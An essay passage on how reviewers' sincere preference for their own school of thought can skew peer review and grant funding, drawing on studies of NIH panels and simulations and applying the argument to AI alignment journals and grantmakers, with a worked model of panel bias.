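Ruth and Daniel can at least challenge each other. If everyone in the field thought as Ruth does, they could all be wrong despite being honest. Lee and Schunn, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, explain how this could happen. Data alone don't determine which theory they support, so scientists need background assumptions to connect data to theory. Reviewers also need such assumptions to judge a manuscript's quality from its contents, and they are less likely to criticise an assumption that their whole community shares.

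Lu and colleagues give the example of deep learning, which now dominates AI but was for decades a minority programme that most of the field had discarded. Reviewers who turned it down may have been sincere, and even reasonable given what computers could do then. They would still have steered money away from what turned out to be the most productive approach.

Reviewers can also be wrong about their own reasons. Lee and Schunn cite an experiment in which the psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. Referees turned most of them down for "serious methodological flaws". Boudreau adds that the journals recognised three of the 12 papers and rejected eight of the other nine. Since the journals normally rejected about 80 per cent of submissions, the experiment is weak evidence that the institutions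 made the difference. But it does show why a reviewer's stated reason, even a respectable one, may not be the real one. The blogger's charitable reading of the panelists depends on their having known their real reasons.

### Why a funder might care when nobody is at fault

A funder doesn't know whether Ruth or Daniel is right, so it may want to keep supporting both methods until better evidence arrives, but reviewers' honest preferences can prevent that. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 scientists who reviewed one another's papers and whose tastes were shaped by their own research. Five of them submitted about ten times as many papers as the rest. In some runs, scientists who submitted more also reviewed more, a policy that several large computer-science conferences have adopted. When the link between submitting and reviewing is set to its strongest, the simulation's formula assigns these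 five roughly a third of the reviewing, compared with a twentieth if everyone reviewed equally. The stronger the link, the more tightly the accepted papers clustered around a few established tastes. Lu and colleagues set the simulation's values by hand and offer it as an illustration of what could happen, not a prediction.

Reviewers' preferences may also discourage applicants. Li told Kellogg Insight that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she says a field that looks "clubby" may put off minority students and those from rural institutions. A laboratory biologist who expects three trackers to review her application has the same reason to give up whether they are loyal to their friends or sincerely think her method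 is poor.

But correcting for reviewers' preferences could also discard real knowledge, and Li tried to measure both the bias and the knowledge. Her 2013 draft covers 93,558 applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1992 to 2005. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Reviewers are likely to cite better scientists more, so she compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of related permanent members, who have more influence on the committee than temporary ones. One more related permanent member raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21 per cent. She attributed 0.5 of those points to bias because they were not explained by the quality of the applications, which she judged by citations to related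 papers. But funding decisions also followed quality over 50 per cent more closely when an applicant had a related permanent member. Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants as unrelated, the funded research would have received 2 to 3 per cent fewer citations.

### What would tell an informed preference from an unwarranted one

If reviewers valued something in related work that citations don't measure, Li would have counted that as bias too. She replies that their decisions should then have followed citations less closely, but the decisions followed citations more closely. This makes the alternative less likely but doesn't exclude it, because a reviewer can be good at spotting work that others will cite and also care about something else. Citations may also reflect a school's preferences. If most pigeon researchers are trackers, they will probably cite tracking papers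 more.

Reading the reviews is unlikely to settle whether this preference is a bias. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) examined ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines. They judged that reviewers can check only one, complete reporting, fairly reliably when the decision is made. They found no reliable standard for novelty and significance at that stage, which makes a self-interested review hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. They would therefore limit each reviewer's influence by having someone else check an important judgment before it counts towards the decision.

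Better evidence would come from comparing scores with what projects achieved, as in the trial that Franzoni registered. If Ruth's preference is informed, the tracking projects she scores at 7 should turn out as well as the laboratory projects she scores at 7. If they turn out worse, she is overrating tracking. The comparison would have to include projects she scored low, so someone would need to fund a few of them. Both camps would also have to agree beforehand on a measure of success, such as whether an independent team can repeat the result.

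Researchers could also test the blogger's explanation by comparing reviewers who tried several methods before choosing one with reviewers who took the only position available. If both groups favour their own method equally, careful choice can't be the main cause. A funder could ask reviewers, before they see any proposals, which other methods they consider as good as their own, then check whether they score proposals using those methods as generously as proposals using their own. Or researchers could show reviewers strong new evidence against their preferred method, which should weaken an informed preference.

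Such evidence could show that Ruth overrates tracking, but people could still disagree about whether she is biased because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the word presupposes an ideal of unbiased review. By Merton's universalism, neither Ruth nor Daniel is biased, because neither cares who applied. Lee and Schunn describe a stricter ideal, impartiality, under which any observer would recognise the same evidence and agree on how it bears on a theory. Ruth and Daniel can't both meet that standard, nor can all the members of any field with a serious dispute about methods. Longino treats objectivity as a property of communities instead of individuals, and asks whether criticism from different points of view can change what a community accepts. By her ideal, Ruth's preference does little harm as long as Daniel is there to challenge it, but a panel of three trackers would fall short even if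 each were completely honest.

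## AI alignment research: what a small pool of reviewers would be expected to do

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, has few reviewers, and they disagree about which problems to work on as well as which methods to use. Ruth and Daniel agree that it is worth finding out how pigeons navigate, but two alignment researchers may each think the other is working on the wrong problem. Cognitive particularism could do a lot of harm in such a field, but no published study has measured it in alignment review. The field's journals and funders have described how they judge work, but any claim about how reviewers' preferences affect the results is a prediction based on other fields.

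### Three ideas of progress

Vanessa Kosoy, a senior editor of the new Alignment Journal, leads research into provable guarantees that an AI agent will be safe. For her school, progress means a theorem, or a mathematical framework in which someone could state one. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who advise the journal, have worked on scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose behaviour they can't check directly. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This school makes progress when it finds a procedure that leads the judge to the right answer on questions she couldn't have settled alone.

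A much smaller group looks for good practical ideas that other researchers have overlooked and builds prototypes of them. The group favours methods that make a system both better aligned and more capable, according to *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Shallow Review's online catalogue of alignment research. The catalogue estimates that 15 people work on this full time.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* was one of the first papers that the Alignment Journal listed as under review. It models an agent whose training guarantees only an imperfect match with human values, and shows when the agent's pursuit of its own values would end in catastrophe. Reviewers from these schools could easily disagree about whether the paper matters, even if they all accepted every proof. A reviewer from Kosoy's school might welcome the theorems and ask for weaker assumptions. An oversight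 researcher might object that nobody in the model supervises the agent after training. Someone who builds prototypes might ask for an agent that avoids the problem and still does useful work.

### The LessWrong review

Around the end of 2022, alignment researchers discussed this difficulty on LessWrong, a forum where much of their work first appears. The forum held a yearly review in which users assessed and voted on older posts. Its organisers invited alignment researchers to take part, and users nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021.

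A researcher named in the invitation as having wanted more review replied that he wasn't optimistic. He expected reviewers to repeat old arguments about whether a piece of work was worth doing, and would have found comments on its details more useful. Another user suggested giving each review two sections, one on importance and one on details. This user thought the field needed more detailed criticism from people with different views, but wasn't sure they could provide it, because a researcher who studies agents in the abstract might not find the faults in a paper about the inner workings of a neural network.

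The first researcher answered that academic reviewers spend most of their effort on details because their field has usually settled which problems are important. He thought that people in alignment often accepted a post's technical claims but disagreed about its value, and that work might be uncontroversial only within a single cluster of like-minded researchers.

If he was right, alignment reviewers' preferences should show up mainly in their marks for importance. We can't estimate the size of that effect from the *PLOS ONE* study, because its reviewers were supposed to ignore importance.

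In the same discussion, someone proposed a journal that would pay alignment experts for careful, fast reviews. The proposer worried that the field might otherwise split into cliques whose members felt good about their own work and ignored other researchers' concerns.

### A journal for foundational work

A journal of roughly this kind opened for submissions on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026). Its homepage then listed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three.

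In its first announcement, the Alignment Journal said it would begin with foundational research, partly because existing journals and conferences lacked suitable reviewers for some of this work. Machine-learning conferences tend to reward better performance on standard tests, and a theorem about agents may not offer that. The journal is partly a response to a problem much like cognitive particularism. Researchers who expect outsiders to undervalue their work have set up a journal where reviewers are more likely to share their standards.

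Those standards exclude other kinds of alignment research. The journal asks for claims that would still be significant if any particular model, dataset or test disappeared. Its editors reject some papers without sending them to reviewers, including papers that describe findings from inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also reject new tests, and unprincipled training techniques judged mainly by performance. A prototype from the neglected-approaches group could be rejected on that last ground even if it worked.

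An open restriction of this kind isn't necessarily unfair, because authors know about it in advance and can submit to a machine-learning conference, where reviewers may have the opposite preference. But it keeps some papers from reaching a reviewer, so comparing reviewers' scores would miss some of the journal's influence on which schools get published.

The choice of editors also affects what the journal covers. When a reader asked whether it would accept very abstract philosophy, the reply was that it could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field, and that a new technical journal could suffer if people thought it soft. The board of eight senior editors now includes Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and the journal lists moral philosophy among the topics it especially welcomes, but it is unlikely to review cognitive science for now.

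### How the journal finds reviewers

The Alignment Journal plans to find reviewers in several ways. Authors can suggest reviewers, but editors will typically invite at most one of them. Any researcher can volunteer to review a paper on the public list, and editors assess volunteers' expertise as they would anyone else's. The journal has also been testing AI tools that recommend reviewers.

The limit on authors' suggestions should stop an author from choosing only friendly reviewers. But three of the journal's first four papers needed only two reviewers, so one friendly reviewer suggested by the author could supply half the opinions. Volunteers are harder to predict, because a paper may attract the author's allies or people waiting for a chance to refute it. The journal argues that any bias among volunteers is probably smaller than among reviewers whom authors choose.

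AI tools could find qualified reviewers whom the editors don't know and the author has never cited. But if editors ask only for the best match in expertise, the tool may keep finding members of the author's school of thought, because the people who publish on mathematical guarantees are those who believe in them. An editor would have to ask separately for someone who knows the mathematics and doubts the approach.

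The journal planned to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 a paper, with more for careful and prompt reports. Payment may attract busy experts, but it is unlikely to change what they recommend, judging by Boudreau's review of experiments.

### AI-written reviews

The Alignment Journal's tentative policy lets reviewers use AI freely if they disclose it and take responsibility for what they submit. The journal may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper, for about $30. It expects to show reviewers this report only after they have submitted their own reviews, so that they don't just adopt the report's conclusions.

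The best evidence on what such reports add comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review without a score. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality. Finding technical errors was among the AI reviews' biggest advantages. They were weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8 per cent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

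Reports like these would help alignment reviewers most with technical details, where their schools disagree least. Models have improved since that conference, so newer ones may judge significance better. But the field has no agreed standard of significance for a model to apply, and a model trained on the field's writings might well give higher ratings to whatever the most prolific school values. If every reviewer consulted the same model, this bias would affect all their reports, and adding more reviewers wouldn't remove it.

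In a small trial at the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, the strongest models' ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. The trial compared only about 33 to 45 pairs of evaluations, so the estimates are very uncertain. Such agreement also doesn't rule out a preference that the models and humans share.

### A few dozen grantmakers

Far more depends on the people who decide which projects get money. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles. Hazell had just spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, but he called the figures a low-confidence estimate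 that had taken him 20 minutes.

Coefficient Giving spent over $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author. If 30 to 60 people directed $1 billion a year, each would direct about $17 million to $33 million. These people also fund policy work and training, so only some of them judge alignment research.

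Grantmakers usually rely on a mix of rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. They also ask outside experts, and when these experts disagree, the grantmaker has to decide whom to trust. The physicists on the British grant committees faced the same problem with referees from rival camps, but they could discuss as a committee how far to trust a report.

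Grantmakers also help to create the proposals they judge. They write calls for the kinds of project they want, suggest research agendas to scientists and recruit founders for new organisations. Hazell quotes a colleague on Coefficient Giving's technical team who spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals. A grantmaker who believes in oversight research may therefore prompt more and better oversight proposals. Oversight research would then receive more of the money even if she scored every proposal impartially.

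Governments also fund this work. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which offers up to £1 million each to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. An expert board guides the project, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). A cognitive scientist could therefore win one of these grants for work that the new journal is unlikely to review.

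### What a shared preference would do to two schools

Suppose schools A and B submit the same number of equally good proposals, and a funder supports the top 20 per cent. School A supplies 70 per cent of the reviewers and school B 30 per cent. Each reviewer adds a bonus of 0.4 standard deviations of the panel's average score to proposals from her own school.

A proposal from A receives an average bonus of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and one from B receives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off for funding is about 1.04 standard deviations above the average score without bonuses. Before the bonus is added, A's proposals therefore need to score 0.76 standard deviations above that average, and B's need to score 0.92.

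| Reviewers | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Half from each school | 20% | 20% |
| 70% from A, 30% from B | 22% | 18% |
| All from A | 26% | 14% |

If each school submits 100 proposals, the 70–30 pool moves about two of the 40 grants from B to A, and a standing panel drawn wholly from A moves five or six. The effect is proportionally larger when money is scarcer. If the panel from A could fund only the top 5 per cent of proposals, it would fund about 7 per cent of A's and 3 per cent of B's.

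The middle row assumes that every proposal's reviewers split exactly 70–30, which a small panel can't do. If the funder draws three people at random from a large pool, the chance that none comes from B is 34 per cent (0.7³). If that panel judges every proposal, B gets the result in the bottom row. The chance that B has a majority is 22 per cent, in which case B does better than A. B's success rate therefore depends heavily on the draw, although its average over many draws stays close to 18 per cent.

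A school with only a tenth of the reviewers has no member on 73 per cent of such panels (0.9³). Suppose it also submits a tenth of the proposals and everyone else belongs to one large school. On average, the small school's success rate falls to about 13 per cent, so it loses more than a third of its grants. The large school's rate rises only to 21 per cent, a gain its members would hardly notice.

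The calculation leaves out a lot. Real researchers may belong to several schools or none, and proposals from different schools may differ in quality. The reviewers in the example also never discuss a proposal, mark rivals down or solicit proposals from friends.

The assumed bonus of 0.4 is also probably too large. At *PLOS ONE*, where each step closer to the author was worth 0.11 points, it would roughly equal the whole gap between co-authors and the most distant reviewers, if three reviewers' scores were averaged. Some of that gap may be due to personal favour. The gap between the two groups of reviewers who had never published with the author would correspond to a bonus of about 0.15. With that smaller bonus, the success rates are 21 and 19 per cent for the 70–30 pool, and 22 and 18 per cent for the panel from A.

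Reviewers might instead penalise proposals from their own school, as the medical-school experiment suggests. If each reviewer marked down her own school's proposals by 0.4, having more reviewers would lower A's success rate. With the 70–30 pool, the success rate would be 18 per cent for A and 22 per cent for B. With a panel drawn wholly from A, it would be 14 per cent for A and 26 per cent for B.

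### Why reviewers might favour their own school

The strongest reason to expect alignment reviewers to favour research like their own is that they have to judge importance. The new journal aims to publish papers that are each the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now, and grantmakers ask how much a project would achieve if it succeeded. A reviewer who thinks only mathematical guarantees will protect people from a very capable AI system will sincerely give a prototype a low mark on either question.

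Unlike the medical-school evaluators, alignment reviewers can usually see who wrote the work. The journal requires authors to post a preprint under their own names, and grantmakers assess the applicants as well as the plan.

Grantmakers also make decisions year after year, so they can build up an area they believe in, as the committee members at the Danish foundation could.

A shortage of time could lead grantmakers to disadvantage unfamiliar schools of thought even if they don't favour their own. Hazell says he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them properly. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whatever would lead him to say no fastest. This saves time for the best proposals, but an unfamiliar idea takes longer to understand and gives a hurried reader more reasons to stop.

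Reviewers should have less motive for personal favouritism when money is plentiful, and Hazell thinks a shortage of grantmakers limits AI safety funding more than a shortage of money does. But larger budgets wouldn't weaken a reviewer's honest belief that their own approach is best.

### Why they might be harder on it

Other features of alignment review point towards a penalty for research that resembles the reviewer's own. The journal's reviewers are meant to check proofs and arguments carefully. A specialist is most likely to find a gap in a proof, while an outsider who can't follow the mathematics may take it on trust. Researchers of every school would count such a gap as an error, so sympathy with the author's aims gives a careful reviewer little reason to overlook it.

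Specialists may also judge grant proposals more harshly, as they did in the medical-school experiment. But many grantmakers are generalists. Hazell writes that the job suits people who prefer breadth to depth, and that grantmakers have to defer to others fairly often. The harsher judgments would then come mainly from the specialists they consult.

Topic and school of thought overlap more in alignment research than in pigeon biology, where researchers from different schools can study the same birds. A researcher who doubts that proofs will ever apply to real AI systems is unlikely to spend her career working on proofs. A reviewer from the author's school will therefore usually be an expert on the author's topic, and could be both more sympathetic and better at finding faults. If the two effects cancelled out, a study that compared only total scores would find no preference.

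A bonus for research that resembles the reviewer's own seems more likely in grantmaking, where reviewers judge importance, know the applicants and can shape an area over years. At the journal, specialists could be harsher than outsiders about correctness but kinder about value.

### Safeguards the field has and lacks

Alignment reviewers can follow the American fellowship panels' rule of cognitive contextualization when a philosopher and a statistician submit different kinds of paper. The rule helps much less when two schools disagree about what alignment research should achieve. According to the journal, the field has few settled conventions about method.

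The journal's criterion of value gives small schools some protection. A paper need only be very valuable to "at least some alignment researchers", so a reviewer who has no use for it could still recommend it to those who do. But she has to know what those researchers need, and a school without a reviewer or an editor may have nobody to explain this to her.

The eight senior editors come from several specialities and jointly handle borderline papers and appeals. An adviser to the journal can act as an ombudsman for complaints against editors. However, the board decides by consensus for now, which could make it hard to accept a paper that one school admires and another considers worthless. A majority vote would make such a paper easier to accept if most editors liked it, but would protect a minority on the board less.

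Each published paper comes with a reviewer's summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, and the journal plans to name reviewers by default when it accepts a paper. Both practices give reviewers a reason to be fair to papers they recommend. They protect rejected authors less, because no summary appears and the reviewers can stay anonymous. The journal acknowledged in its plans that a reviewer could unjustly get a good paper rejected without being identified.

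Those plans did not settle the policy on conflicts of interest or the mix of reviewers for each paper. A strict ban on colleagues as reviewers could leave a group of 15 people with no sympathetic reviewer. An editor could avoid this by asking a colleague from the group to explain the approach in an advisory report, and leaving the recommendation to other reviewers.

Grantmakers have to justify their choices to senior staff, who can challenge them. But senior staff often know less about the subject, so they may have to trust the grantmaker, much as Lamont's panelists trusted the only specialist on the panel. Hazell's remark that every organisation has blind spots suggests that colleagues don't always notice what a grantmaker misses.

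Several funders give an applicant more than one chance, but how much this helps a small school depends on whether the funders think differently. Suppose two funders decide independently and each behaves like the panel drawn wholly from A. A proposal from A has about a 45 per cent chance of winning at least one grant, compared with 27 per cent for one from B. If one funder's reviewers all come from A and the other's all come from B, both schools have a 36 per cent chance. In practice the decisions won't be independent, because 80,000 Hours advises grantmakers to consider whether other funders passed over a proposal for good reasons. One funder's dislike of a school could therefore also reduce its chances with another.

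The guide says the field will need dozens of new grantmakers. With more staff, fewer proposals would go unread, which should help unfamiliar work. But if funders recruit mainly from the schools they already support, the new staff will bring the same preferences.

### Measuring the preference

The journal could test for cognitive particularism by asking reviewers which approaches they find promising, then giving each paper one reviewer from the author's school and one from another. It would need about 175 papers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between co-authors and the most distant reviewers at *PLOS ONE*. Detecting a gap as small as the one between the two groups of non-co-authors in the *PLOS ONE* study would require more than 1,000 papers for the same chance. The journal expects few submissions at first and says it lacks the numbers for much statistical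 work.

A large funder could collect the data sooner. According to 80,000 Hours, a single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. If a funder picked 175 of them and had two outside experts score each one separately for soundness and importance, it could look for the larger gap in one round. It would have to choose the experts at random within each school and record their scores before they spoke to the grantmaker. Even so, the scores would not reflect any preference that had already influenced which projects people proposed.
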